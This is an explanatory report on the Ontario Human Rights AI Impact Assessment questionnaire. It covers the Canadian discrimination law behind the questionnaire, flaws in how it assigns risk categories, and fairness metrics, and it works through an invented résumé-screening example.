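# The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment of the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission

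## What the tool is for and the discrimination law behind it

The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (HRIA), by the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, is a voluntary questionnaire for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. An organization uses it to work out whether an AI system may discriminate against people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, and then to look for ways to reduce the harm. The questions are based on Canadian human rights law, especially the Ontario Human Rights Code ("the Code"). This report covers the November 2024 version, which the two commissions said in spring 2026 they were revising.

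The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent law reform agency at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) is the statutory body that promotes and protects human rights in the province. In the LCO's account of its design choices, *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder*, Lindsay and Thomas (2025) trace the project to the LCO's 2022 report *Accountable AI*, which concluded that Ontario should have its own human rights assessment for AI. The LCO then brought in the OHRC as a partner, and the two worked closely with the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the OHRC's federal counterpart. The OHRC announced the tool on 6 November 2024 in *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies* (2024), and called on the Ontario government, employers and everyone else with duties under human rights law to use it. The LCO's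 launch notice, *LCO and OHRC release Human Rights AI Impact Assessment*, presents it as the first such assessment based specifically on Canadian human rights law.

An impact assessment is a structured way of documenting a project, evaluating its effects and assigning responsibility for them. Environmental and privacy assessments are older examples, and the LCO saw a need for one on discrimination. Lindsay and Thomas report that many Canadian organizations were already writing AI policies on data security, privacy and copyright, but that many of these policies left out human rights or borrowed from foreign law and international "ethical AI" principles. In its consultations, the LCO also found widespread inexperience with human rights law and misunderstanding of it. This helps explain why the HRIA is partly a teaching document, with boxes of legal explanation beside its questions.

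The HRIA is intended for any organization, public or private, that designs, implements or relies on an AI system. This includes a software vendor as well as the hospital or landlord that buys the product. The LCO and OHRC mean it to cover "any algorithm, automated decision-making system or artificial intelligence system". Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet formula that ranks rental applicants. This breadth suits the subject, since a landlord's liability for discrimination does not depend on how sophisticated the formula is. The HRIA focuses on Ontario law. The LCO and OHRC suggest that organizations elsewhere in Canada could use it too, but each province has its own human rights statute, so a user in British Columbia would have to check the local differences.

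### Which law binds whom

Three laws do most of the work, and they bind different people.

| Law | Who must obey it | Where a complaint goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Human Rights Code | Public and private bodies in Ontario, in jobs, housing, services, contracts, and unions and professional associations | Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario |
| Canadian Human Rights Act | Federal departments and agencies, and federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies | Canadian Human Rights Commission |
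| Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms | Governments only | The courts |

A retailer in Toronto must therefore comply with the Code, a bank in the same city with the federal Act, and a provincial ministry with both the Code and the Charter. The Charter is much broader than the two statutes. It includes rights to liberty, a fair trial and free expression, while the Code focuses on equality.

The OHRC helped write the HRIA, but it does not decide cases. Under Ontario's *Human Rights Code* (1990), a person who believes someone has infringed their rights applies directly to the Tribunal, normally within one year. The Tribunal can order compensation, including for injury to dignity, and can direct a party to change its future practices. A court can also award compensation, but nobody can sue over a breach of the Code alone. The OHRC can bring its own application in the public interest or intervene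 in someone else's.

The protected grounds vary with the setting. In employment, the Code lists sixteen, including race, creed, family status and disability. "Receipt of public assistance" is protected only in housing, and "record of offences" only in employment. The HRIA explains "record of offences" as "criminal record", which is misleading because the statutory definition covers only pardoned convictions and convictions under provincial law. An employer whose screening software rejects people with unpardoned criminal convictions does not discriminate on this ground, although the practice could still disproportionately affect a racial group and raise a problem on the ground of race.

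Under section 47(2), the Code prevails over other Ontario legislation unless that legislation specifically states that it applies despite the Code, an exception that the textbook chapter *Human Rights (Rights and Responsibilities)* on vLex also notes. Lawyers call statutes that rank above ordinary ones in this way "quasi-constitutional".

The LCO and OHRC go further, writing in a box on "paramountcy" that "human rights take priority over all other laws in Canada". That claim is too broad. It omits the exception in section 47(2) and ignores the division of powers, under which the Code, a provincial statute, cannot override a federal one. The Code also gives way to, for example, the constitutional rights of Ontario's separate schools and the minimum drinking age. Even the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights, and its section 33 lets a legislature set aside the equality guarantee for renewable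 periods of five years. In one passage, Lindsay and Thomas more carefully call human rights paramount "with rare exceptions", but elsewhere they omit the qualification.

The overstatement matters most for privacy. In the same box, the makers warn that an organization cannot defend itself by arguing that privacy law kept it from finding out that it was discriminating. For many private companies in Ontario, the main privacy statute is federal, so the Code's primacy cannot settle a conflict between that statute and the Code. The warning is probably still sound, because ignorance is no defence to a discrimination claim.

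### What a claimant must show

The HRIA illustrates the law with the example of an employer who requires every employee to work on Friday evenings. The rule doesn't mention religion, but an employee who keeps the Jewish Sabbath, which begins at sunset on Friday, would have to choose between their faith and their job.

The employee's case follows a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012). A claimant must show three things:

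- a characteristic that human rights law protects;
- an adverse impact, in a setting that the law covers;
- a link between them, in that the characteristic was a factor in the impact.

Here the characteristic is creed, the impact is lost pay or dismissal, and the link is that the religion forbids the work. A colleague who misses a Friday evening hockey league is also inconvenienced but has no claim, because playing hockey is not a protected ground. Religion need only be "a factor" in the impact, so the employee need not prove that it was the only cause or the main one.

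*Moore* concerned Jeffrey Moore, a boy with severe dyslexia in North Vancouver. His school district closed the centre that offered the intensive help he needed, and his family moved him to a private school. The lower courts had compared Jeffrey with other pupils with special needs and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because it would let a district cut every special program without ever facing a claim. The Court treated the service as education in general, and special education as the way Jeffrey could get access to it.

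The case arose under British Columbia's statute, but Ontario adjudicators apply the same test. Riverview Legal's *Systemic Discrimination (Meaning)* reproduces a 2024 decision in which the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario applied the test to a claim against a long-term care home.

An employer can discriminate without intending to, for example by drawing up a work schedule without thinking about the Sabbath. Under section 11 of the Code, a neutral requirement infringes a person's rights if it results in the exclusion, restriction or preference of a group that shares a protected ground, unless the employer can justify it. The Code calls this "constructive discrimination", though "adverse effect discrimination" is the more common name. One practical reason for looking at results, as the Supreme Court observed in 1999, is that an employer who wanted to discriminate would rarely write an openly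 discriminatory rule when neutral wording had the same effect. An organization that uses AI therefore remains liable even if neither it nor its vendor knew that the system discriminated.

### What the employer can answer

An employee who proves these points has a *prima facie* case, which succeeds unless the employer answers it. The burden of proof then moves to the employer. The leading authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999), known as *Meiorin* after the firefighter in the case.

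Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for British Columbia for three years, and her supervisors found her work satisfactory. The province then introduced fitness tests, including a 2.5-kilometre run in 11 minutes. On her fourth attempt she was 49.4 seconds too slow, and she lost her job. Between 65 and 70 percent of male applicants passed the tests on their initial attempts, compared with 35 percent of women. No credible evidence showed that the work required the level of aerobic capacity set by the run. The researchers who designed the tests had mostly measured how people performed and used the averages as minimum standards, without analysing women's and men's results separately.

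The Court held that to justify such a standard, an employer must prove that it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary for that purpose, and that the standard is in fact reasonably necessary. To meet the third requirement, the employer must show that it cannot accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. British Columbia proved the first two, including its good faith, but not the third, and Meiorin got her job back.

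For the Friday shift, the employer could probably show purpose and honesty easily if, for example, deliveries arrive on Friday evenings and somebody has to unload them. Necessity would be harder to show, because the employee might be able to swap with a colleague or work on Sunday instead. The employer has a duty to accommodate, which means adapting to needs that arise from a protected ground, up to the point of undue hardship. The Code lists cost, outside sources of funding, and health and safety as the factors in judging hardship. A warehouse with forty people on the shift could hardly show undue hardship. A clinic with two employees that would have to close on Fridays has a better argument, but it would need evidence. Complaints from colleagues are unlikely to carry much weight, because the Court in *Meiorin* refused to let the attitudes of people who wanted to keep a discriminatory practice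 decide the matter.

The employer must also have looked for alternatives. In *Moore*, the school district cited a real budget crisis. Its defence failed because it had kept an outdoor school that cost about as much as the centre it closed, and had never assessed what else it could offer pupils like Jeffrey. An employer that never considered a shift swap would be in a similar position, and so, presumably, would a company that never asked whether a different model or a human reviewer could do the job.

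The HRIA treats hardship more loosely than the Code does. In one box, the LCO and OHRC add an organization's size, resources, nature and structure to the Code's short list of factors. Size and resources can be considered as part of cost, but it is less clear where nature and structure would fit.

*Meiorin* also changed what an employer may have to fix. Earlier law distinguished direct discrimination from adverse effect discrimination. An unjustified rule that discriminated directly was struck down, while a neutral rule with an adverse effect stayed in force and the employer only had to accommodate the individual. To show how arbitrary this distinction was, the Court gave the example of a rule requiring Friday work, which could be described as neutral or as a ban on hiring anyone whose religion forbids working on Fridays. The Court therefore adopted a single approach under which the rule itself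 is scrutinized. An archived guide from the Canadian Human Rights Commission (2024) confirms that the unified test covers both kinds of discrimination and applies to service providers as well as employers. A scoring system may therefore still be unlawful even if the organization using it exempts the one applicant who complains.

Ontario's statute still keeps some of the old distinction. The defence in section 11 is for requirements that are neutral on their face. An employer who refused outright to hire Jews would need a specific exception elsewhere in the Code, such as the one for religious organizations that serve their own community. On that reading, software that takes creed as an input is harder to defend than software that disadvantages a religious group through a requirement about working hours.

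### When different treatment is lawful

Some unequal treatment needs no such defence. Section 14 of the Code protects special programs, which relieve hardship or help disadvantaged groups achieve equal opportunity. For example, if the employer found that its Friday rule had kept observant Jews out of supervisory jobs for years, it could open a training course for them. Employees outside the group could not successfully claim that the course infringed their rights, as long as it met the terms of section 14. An organization other than the Crown can ask the OHRC to designate a program as a special program for up to five years. Designation is optional, but in a later case it counts as proof that the program qualifies unless there is evidence to the contrary.

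The LCO and OHRC warn users several times that exceptions are rare, which is sensible advice for an organization tempted to excuse itself. But the Code contains more exceptions than the warning implies, and some apply to businesses that rely heavily on automated scoring. Insurers may distinguish by age, sex, marital status, family status or disability in several kinds of policy if they have reasonable and genuine grounds. Landlords may use income information, credit checks and rental history to select tenants, in the manner that the regulations prescribe. Insurers and landlords who use the tool therefore need legal advice as well.

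### Why it covers only discrimination

Despite its broad title, the HRIA assesses only one human right, the right to be free from discrimination. During early consultations, human rights experts objected that an assessment limited to bias and discrimination could miss other violations. Lindsay and Thomas call the concern legitimate and cite critics of police biometric surveillance, who have pointed to its risks for privacy, freedom of speech and freedom of association. A facial recognition system could work equally well on every group in a city and still let the police track everyone who attends a protest.

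The LCO gives four reasons for staying narrow:

- Many existing assessments already deal with privacy, data security and data quality, but do not treat discrimination thoroughly.
- Discrimination is complex enough to need a tool of its own, and a tool that covered everything would be too general or too long.
- The HRIA is for private as well as public bodies, and rights such as freedom of expression and association bind only governments.
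- Discrimination is what the OHRC's mandate and Ontario human rights law cover.

The argument from complexity is persuasive, given how much law a single work schedule involves. The argument from existing assessments is weaker, because it works only if an organization actually carries them out, and the LCO names privacy and data security as subjects they cover, not expression or association. The Charter's limited reach doesn't help much with the experts' example either, because the police are a public body and the Charter binds them. The two commissions could have added a supplement for governments without burdening private firms. Instead, the HRIA flags surveillance, privacy and free speech as further concerns where a system uses biometrics, and advises organizations to use other assessments alongside it. A police service that completed only the HRIA would have examined whether its system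 treats groups unequally, but would still need to assess whether the surveillance itself is justified.

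## How Part A sorts an AI system into six categories

The HRIA has two parts. In Part A, an organization answers 26 questions about its AI system and uses the answers to place the system in one of six categories. Part B contains questions about reducing risk, and the category determines how much of Part B the organization should work through.

The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) published the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment (HRIA)* (2024) in November 2024. The Law Commission called a revision "forthcoming" in April 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In June, the Law Commission's publication page still listed only the 2024 version. In early November, the OHRC was urging businesses to consult the tool, according to *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code* (Dino, 2026), which does not mention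 a new edition.

The LCO and OHRC want the assessment team to include people with technical, legal, human rights and business knowledge and someone from community advocacy. The team should complete the assessment while the idea is being developed, again before release, then every year and within ninety days of a material change. Ninety days is generous, since an employer that retrained its hiring software in January could use the new version until April before anyone reassessed it.

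An invented example shows how the questions work. A Toronto company uses software to screen résumés for a warehouse job. It receives applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the software advances 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%), partly because it marks down gaps in work history.

### Purpose, context and the people affected: questions 1 to 13

Questions 1 to 4 call for written answers about what the system does, what it is for, whom it could help or harm, and why the organization prefers AI to the alternatives. The company might write that the software saves its recruiters time and could harm qualified applicants by wrongly rejecting them. The obvious alternative is for the recruiters to read the résumés themselves, which would take 20 hours at three minutes each. These answers do not directly affect the category, but the company will need the same facts at question 22,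 when it considers whether it can justify unequal results.

Questions 5 to 9 are about use and context, and the user ticks "yes", "no" or "don't know":

- **5:** Does the system make a decision, or provide information or a score that may influence one?
- **6:** Does it make or aid decisions in an area that human rights law covers, such as employment, housing or health care?
- **7:** Does it use biometric tools, such as facial recognition or gait analysis?
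- **8:** Does it track behaviour, such as keystrokes or purchasing habits?
- **9:** Can it influence, elicit or predict behaviour, expression and emotion on a large scale, as a chatbot or search engine might?

Question 5 matters most, because categories III to VI all require a "yes" to it. A referral or one small step in a longer process counts as a decision. The LCO and OHRC exclude systems for "casual everyday tasks", such as text editors and digital assistants, but anyone completing the assessment should apply that exclusion by task rather than by type of product. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a digital assistant and asks for a shortlist is using it to influence a decision.

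A system may be at high risk if the answer is "yes" to question 5 and to at least one of questions 6 to 9. If the answer is "yes" to question 5 but "no" to the other four, the system is not at high risk on this basis. If the answer to question 5 is "no", the system is not at high risk for now, although a "yes" to any of the other four means that human rights issues could still arise. For the résumé screener, the answers are "yes" to questions 5 and 6 and "no" to questions 7, 8 and 9. A retailer that set individual prices based on customers' purchasing habits, a form of the surveillance pricing in Dino's report, would also answer "yes" to question 8.

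Questions 10 to 13 concern the people affected. Question 10 is whether the system operates in an area with past concerns about bias, such as age discrimination in job applications or the use of postal codes in credit scoring. For questions 11 and 12, the user describes the people exposed to the system. Question 13 is whether the system could affect a historically disadvantaged group. A "yes" to question 10 or 13 classifies the system as high-risk. If neither this group of questions nor the previous one produces a high-risk finding, the organization may stop.

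The answer to both questions is "yes" for the screener, as it would be for many other systems. Women and people with disabilities use almost every service, so few systems that deal with the public could honestly get a "no" to question 13. Most of the useful sorting therefore has to happen later.

### Whether results differ, and whether the law allows it: questions 14 to 22

The company answers this group of questions after building the system but before deploying it. For question 14, it describes the people the software selects or flags, and for question 15, it checks whether the results differ by protected ground. The company answers "yes" to question 15 because 30% of men and 18% of women advance.

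The LCO and OHRC write that there is "no universal measure" of how large the disparity has to be, but that the pattern must be significant and not just the result of chance. A user can test for chance. The software advances 24% of applicants overall, so the standard error of the gap between two groups of 200 is about 4.3 percentage points. The 12-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 200 trials. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied and the software had advanced 15 and 9 of them, the gap would still be 12 points but only 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A small employer with that result would have to decide for itself how to answer the question.

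"Significant" is also ambiguous. A very large employer could find a one-point gap that was almost certainly not due to chance but made little difference to anyone. The French edition, the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Évaluation de l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits de la personne* (2024), is clearer because it requires the impact to be "important", meaning substantial, as well as more than chance.

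Question 16 concerns proxies. The company has to find out which factors the software relies on and whether any correlate with a protected ground. The assessment's examples include gaps in work experience, because women are more likely to take time off for childcare, and competitive sports, which can stand in for being male. The company therefore answers "yes" for the screener.

Question 17 is whether the system attributes to people characteristics that the data do not explicitly contain. The example assumes that the screener scores only what is on the résumé, so the answer is "no". But the question also covers systems that rely on "a statistical model of human behaviour", which could describe any software trained to predict who will make a good employee. On that reading, almost every predictive system would count as treating people differently, even if its results were equal.

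An organization that answers "yes" to any of questions 15, 16 and 17 goes to question 20, and one that answers "no" to all three goes to question 23. An organization that cannot answer them goes to questions 18 and 19, where it records what it cannot test, identifies the cause and considers whether it could estimate the missing information or start collecting it. For the screener, the answer to question 18 is "no" if we assume that the company has usable data on every ground, though real employers will often have less. Question 18 also covers combinations of grounds, and a company with 200 female applicants may have too few Black women among them to test for discrimination against that group.

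If an organization cannot test its system for differential treatment, the LCO and OHRC call its position "precarious" and advise it to consider the same steps as if it had found such treatment. This is strict but sensible, since an organization could otherwise get a better category by not collecting data.

Questions 20 to 22 deal with whether the law permits the difference. Question 20 is whether the system's purpose is to advance a historically disadvantaged group, as a special program would. The screener does not have that purpose. Question 21 is whether being excluded from the results, or included in them, harms people. Exclusion harms a job applicant, while inclusion harms someone a fraud detector flags. The women the screener rejects lose a chance at a job, so the answer is "yes".

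At question 22, the company must say whether it has a justifiable reason, supported by evidence that using another system, or none, would cause undue hardship. The answer is "no", because few companies could call the 20 hours of reading undue hardship, and the software could probably rank applicants without penalizing gaps.

### Accommodation and children: questions 23 to 26

In the last group, the organization considers whether the system is equally available and accessible to everyone, and whether it has tested this with people who have different disabilities, languages and cultures. One example is an app that sorts clients by urgency of need, where people who cannot use the app may need another way to get service. The final two questions cover children's rights and best interests, and whether the organization monitors for harm to children. These four questions have no boxes to tick and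 lead to no branches, but the LCO and OHRC warn that an organization that has not considered and addressed accommodation may be violating its obligations.

### The six categories

The user then matches the answers to a category. Concern rises with the number.

| Category | Answers required | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| I. Not high risk | 5 "yes" or "no"; 6–10 and 13 all "no" | Reassess every year and after a meaningful change |
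| II. High risk, low stakes | 5 "no"; at least one "yes" among 6–9 and 13 | Monitor for drift and for more significant uses; reassess every year and after a material change |
| III. High risk, no differential treatment | 5 "yes"; at least one "yes" among 6–10 and 13; 15–17 all "no" | Make sure the testing is reliable and continue it; apply Part B measures |
| IV. High risk, cannot assess differential treatment | 5 "yes"; at least one "yes" among 6–10 and 13; 18 "yes" | Act as if treatment differed; improve the assessment |
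| V. High risk, differential treatment within an exception | 5 "yes"; at least one "yes" among 6–10 and 13; at least one "yes" among 15–17; 18–19 not applicable; "yes" to one of 20–22 | Keep auditing and monitoring; follow Part B, especially internal review, explainability, data quality and consultation |
| VI. High risk, differential treatment unjustified or in doubt | As for V, but 20–22 all "no" | Consider limiting or abandoning the system; carry out all of Part B; test whether the system meets its objectives |

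### Faults that could mislead a user

According to the assessment's explanations, the résumé screener clearly belongs in category VI, because it disadvantages women in a way that matters to them and that the company cannot justify. But the rules as written put it in category V, among the lawful exceptions.

The cause is question 21. A "yes" to it means that people are harmed, whereas a "yes" to question 20 or 22 helps the organization, because the system is then a special program or has a justifiable reason. Category V nevertheless accepts a "yes" to any of the three, so the harm to the rejected women is enough to qualify the screener for an exception. Category VI requires "no" to all three, so no system that harms people can reach it. It can include only systems for which the user answered "no" to question 21, and the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment describes the differential treatment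 in such cases as "likely not discrimination" in its note to that question.

The note to question 22 contains a related error. It says that differential treatment is "likely not discrimination" if users have no justifiable reason for it. This is the reverse of the law, under which an employer that cannot justify a discriminatory standard loses the case. The same sentence appears under question 21, where it is correct, so it may be a copying error.

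Because of these errors, the company would read that its screener is probably not discriminating and then see it placed in the category for lawful exceptions. It would find instructions to keep auditing the software, but none to consider abandoning it. The heading of category V does warn that exceptions are rare and that the organization should involve lawyers and human rights experts, and a competent lawyer would probably notice the problem. A small company without a lawyer might keep the completed form as evidence that its software was lawful.

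The fault also affects systems that an organization cannot test. Users in category IV are supposed to act as if treatment differed, but those who answered "yes" to one of questions 20 to 22 are sent to category V instead. If the company had never recorded applicants' sex, its "yes" to question 21 would also send it to category V, which undoes much of the strictness about missing data.

Until the makers revise the tool, users can correct this themselves. A "yes" to question 22 should mean that the treatment is likely lawful. Category V should require at least one of three answers: "yes" to question 20, "no" to question 21 or "yes" to question 22. Category VI should require "no" to question 20, "yes" to question 21 and "no" to question 22.

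Question 5 causes a different problem, because a "no" rules out every category above II, whatever the user discovers later. For example, a hospital might have a voice-controlled navigation kiosk that often fails to understand people with speech disabilities. The LCO and OHRC say question 5 does not cover navigation tools, so the hospital answers "no". Even if it then answers "yes" to question 13 and, after testing, to question 15, the kiosk is still in category II, "High Risk and low stakes", where the advice is to monitor and reassess. But a hospital can discriminate against patients by giving them worse service, even if it makes no decision about them.

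Accommodation does not affect the category. Suppose the résumé screener advanced men and women equally and did well in every other test, but its application page did not work with blind people's screen-reading software. Blind applicants would be missing from the data, so comparing results would not reveal the problem. The screener could be placed in category III, under the heading "no differential treatment". A user who finds that a system is not high-risk may never reach the accommodation questions, although the duty to accommodate does not depend on risk level.

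Question 16 has one set of boxes for two questions: whether the organization has tested which factors the system relies on, and whether any of those factors correlate with a protected ground. A company that tested and found no correlation could therefore tick "yes" and appear to have a problem, while one that never tested could tick "no" and appear to have none. Users can avoid this by answering only the part about correlation and ticking "don't know" if they have not tested.

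The categories also handle partial knowledge poorly. A company that finds that its system treats men and women differently, but cannot test for race, would answer "yes" to questions 15 and 18. Categories V and VI require question 18 to be not applicable, so the company falls into category IV, for systems that it "cannot assess", even though it has found a difference. The heading of category VI covers organizations that are "questioning" whether a difference is justifiable, but its rule requires three "no" answers and does not allow "don't know".

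All of this comes from a literal reading of the text, which does not show that any organization has put a system in the wrong category. A user who relied on the explanations would often get the right result.

### Slips, and the French text

Other faults are less likely to do harm. For example, if a user answers "yes" only to question 10, the system fits no category, because category I requires "no" to that question, category II doesn't consider it, and the other categories require "yes" to question 5. But an area with a history of bias will nearly always involve a disadvantaged group, so the user would also answer "yes" to question 13, and the system would go into category II.

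Part A gives conflicting labels to a system if the answers are "no" to questions 5, 10 and 13 but "yes" to question 9. The system is "not at high risk" under the rules for questions 5 to 9, but "High Risk and low stakes" in the results. The advice is similar either way, but an organization reporting its risk level to a customer would not know which label to use. There are also two errors in the category instructions. Users in category IV are directed to the steps in category IV, which must be a mistake for category VI. Category VI refers to questions 1 to 35 of Part B, which has only 33 questions.

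The French edition corrects the reference in category IV but has the same errors at questions 21 and 22 and in categories II and V, so those errors are not just misprints in the English text. Category VI is slightly different in French. It requires "no" to questions 20, 21 "ou" (or) 22, so on a literal reading the résumé screener belongs in both V and VI.

The French edition has mistakes that the English does not. Question 18 sends users who cannot test their system to question 21, skipping the questions about special programs and the cause of the gap. In the rules for questions 5 to 9, a system is not at high risk if the user answers "yes" to question 5 and "no" to "one or more" of the others, where the English has "every". The answers for the screener are "yes" to question 6 and "no" to question 7, so a user of the French edition would find it both at high risk and not at high risk.

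## What Part B asks organizations to do, and who checks the answers

Part B of the November 2024 HRIA has 33 questions about reducing the risks found in Part A. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission intend the questions to suggest steps as well as gather information. For example, in question 28, organizations report whether an independent third party conducted their audit, which suggests that one should. But few of the questions come with a standard for judging the answer, so a lot depends on who fills in the form and whether anyone else reads it.

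The résumé screener is a useful test case because it falls in category VI according to the makers' explanations, so the company should carry out all of Part B.

### When to assess, and with whom

The LCO and OHRC recommend assessing a system at the idea stage, before release to outsiders, within ninety days of a material change, and every year. During the LCO's consultations, many developers worried about requirements that would apply while they were still trying out models. Lindsay and Thomas reply that developers already think about privacy well before any formal privacy assessment, and they hope thinking about human rights will become a similar habit. An early assessment can only be partial. The company cannot compare selection rates before the screener exists, but it can ask whether to score gaps in work history at all, while dropping the idea would still take almost no work.

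The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment does not define "material change". Retraining the screener on new applications would presumably count, but a vendor might update its software every few weeks without telling the company what changed. The company could write its own definition into the contract, such as any update that changes more than 5% of the results on a fixed set of test résumés.

Nearly everyone the LCO consulted supported a team with mixed expertise, though many thought it impractical to involve every kind of expert each time. Question 3 lists possible members, including data scientists, lawyers, community members, procurement officers and senior managers. Not everyone has to attend every meeting, and the assessment sets no minimum team size, so a single manager could fill in the whole form.

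### Internal procedures: questions 1 to 6

The first six questions are about responsibility inside the organization. They cover whether it has a process for regular review, what stage the system has reached, how often the team meets, who hears about a problem and has the authority to fix it, who oversees the assessment, and whether staff can raise concerns safely.

A good answer would name the people responsible and say what they have the power to do. The warehouse company might write that its team meets every three months, that recruiters report problems to the head of human resources, and that she can switch the screener off the same day. A weak answer would be that "management" deals with concerns as they arise. The form allows either answer. The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment's only guidance on how often teams should meet is that they should do so often if a high-risk system shows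 unequal treatment.

Question 6 covers whether the organization protects whistleblowers, but not what that protection should include. In January 2026, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission were more specific in *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They want whistleblowers to be able to report to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal, and each institution to designate someone who can pause or retire an unsafe system. Those principles are for the public sector, but a private company could adopt both ideas.

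### Disclosure, data and explainability: questions 7 to 20

Questions 7 to 9 are about what the organization tells people. Question 7 covers where people affected by the system can learn about it, and whether they receive and understand the information. Question 8 covers disclosure to the public and lists things an organization might release, such as source code, details of the data, and the factors the system uses and their weights. Question 9 is about publishing the assessment itself, or parts of it, such as the risk level and test results.

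For the screener, a full answer might include a notice in the job advertisement that software ranks applications, a list of the main factors, and a contact for applicants who want a person to review their application. But the company could answer "none" to questions 8 and 9 and still complete the form. The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment does not specify which items an organization should publish, or when a trade secret justifies withholding something.

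Questions 10 to 19 are about data, including its accuracy, its biases, whether it represents the people affected, who collected it and why, and whether it is going out of date. Question 14 covers synthetic data, meaning artificial records an organization generates to fill gaps or correct imbalances. Questions 18 and 19 cover privacy expertise and compliance.

Question 10 has an example close to the warehouse case. If a company dominated by white men trains résumé software on its existing or previously successful employees, the software will favor people who resemble them. Collecting more résumés from women would not necessarily help, because a dataset could be half women and still record that recruiters had rejected most of them for career breaks. Question 13, on bias embedded in the data, therefore matters separately from question 11, on whether the data is representative. The company should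 describe how it chose its training examples and who decided which past applicants were good. Question 12 is whether the data is of "sufficient" quality, and the company has to decide for itself what is sufficient.

Question 20 is about explainability, which means making a system or its decisions understandable. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that a two-year gap lowered an applicant's score by 15 points. A general explanation covers how the system works as a whole. The LCO and OHRC note that the law may sometimes require an organization to understand how a system reached its result. The employer in *Meiorin* lost because it could not show that its running test was necessary, and a company that cannot say what its software measures would struggle to show that the software is necessary. Question 20 does not cover whether anyone has checked the explanation. This matters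 because explanation software often uses a simplified model of the real system, and that model can be wrong.

### Consultation: questions 21 to 26

Questions 21 to 26 cover whom the organization consulted and whether that included communities the system might harm. They also cover whether the people consulted learned enough about AI and had enough time to give useful feedback, and what the organization did with their feedback.

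The warehouse company might record that it met a women's employment centre and a disability organization before buying the screener, that the centre warned about penalizing parental leave, and that the company then removed work gaps from the score. Question 26 covers that last step. It is probably the most revealing of the six, because a company that held ten meetings and changed nothing could answer the other five impressively. The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment does not set a number of meetings, recommend paying participants, or require an organization that rejects advice to explain why.

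### Audits and fairness metrics: questions 27 to 31

In questions 27 to 30, the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment asks whether the organization has audited the system for discrimination, whether an independent third party did the audit, whether anyone has considered the results, and whether there is a plan for more testing. It does not specify what an audit must include.

In question 31, the organization reports which fairness metric it used, why it chose it, what it found, and any reason the results might be unreliable. The form lists six metrics without defining them. Four of them are enough to show the problem. Below, P(advanced | man) means the probability that the software advances an applicant, given that the applicant is a man.

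- Demographic parity means that the software advances the same share of each group: P(advanced | man) = P(advanced | woman).
- Equal opportunity means that it advances the same share of the qualified people in each group: P(advanced | qualified, man) = P(advanced | qualified, woman).
- Equalized odds, which the form calls "equal odds", adds a second condition to equal opportunity: P(advanced | unqualified, man) = P(advanced | unqualified, woman).
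- Positive predictive value is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. Parity means P(qualified | advanced, man) = P(qualified | advanced, woman).

The other two are false positive rate parity, which is the second condition in equalized odds, and parity of negative predictive value, the share of rejected applicants who are unqualified. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats equal positive and negative predictive values as one requirement, while the HRIA lists them separately.

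Suppose the company's recruiters read all 400 résumés as a test and label 80 of the men and 45 of the women qualified. The software advances 48 of those men and 27 of those women, along with 12 men and 9 women the recruiters labelled unqualified.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants advanced | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Share of qualified applicants advanced | 48 of 80 (60%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
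| Share of unqualified applicants advanced | 12 of 120 (10%) | 9 of 155 (5.8%) |
| Share of advanced applicants who are qualified | 48 of 60 (80%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |

The software satisfies equal opportunity exactly but falls far short of demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds, because it advances unqualified men more often than unqualified women. Judged by positive predictive value, it looks slightly lenient towards women, since the women it advances are less likely to be qualified than the men. A company that wanted to look good could calculate all the metrics and report only equal opportunity. Having to explain the choice discourages this a little, but reporting all the metrics would be better.

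The company could not fix the problem just by requiring every metric to be equal. Even a perfect screener, which advanced all 80 qualified men and all 45 qualified women and nobody else, would advance 40% of men and 22.5% of women. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) gives this as a known flaw of demographic parity, which rules out perfect predictions whenever the outcome is correlated with the protected characteristic. Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), proposed equalized odds as an alternative. Under their definition, results can differ between groups only to the extent that the outcome being predicted differs, so the test depends heavily on how "qualified" is defined.

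### Why metrics cannot replace legal analysis

The LCO and OHRC warn that metrics testing does not replace analysing discrimination under human rights law. Suppose, for example, that the screener's recruiters had learned to distrust career breaks and wrongly labelled 30 capable women unqualified, and the software rejected all 30. The true number of qualified women would then be 75, of whom the software advanced 27, or 36%, compared with 60% of qualified men. The screener would have appeared to provide equal opportunity only because the software shared the recruiters' bias.

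Even with perfect labels, the metrics would not settle the questions a tribunal has to decide. A woman rejected because of a childcare gap would argue that her sex was a factor in losing a job opportunity. The company would then have to show that penalizing gaps was reasonably necessary and that it could not accommodate her without undue hardship. Showing that other qualified women advanced at the same rate as men would not establish either point.

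The software might also fail demographic parity and still be lawful if the job required a forklift licence that fewer women held, and the company could prove that the licence was necessary and that it could not reasonably train new hires.

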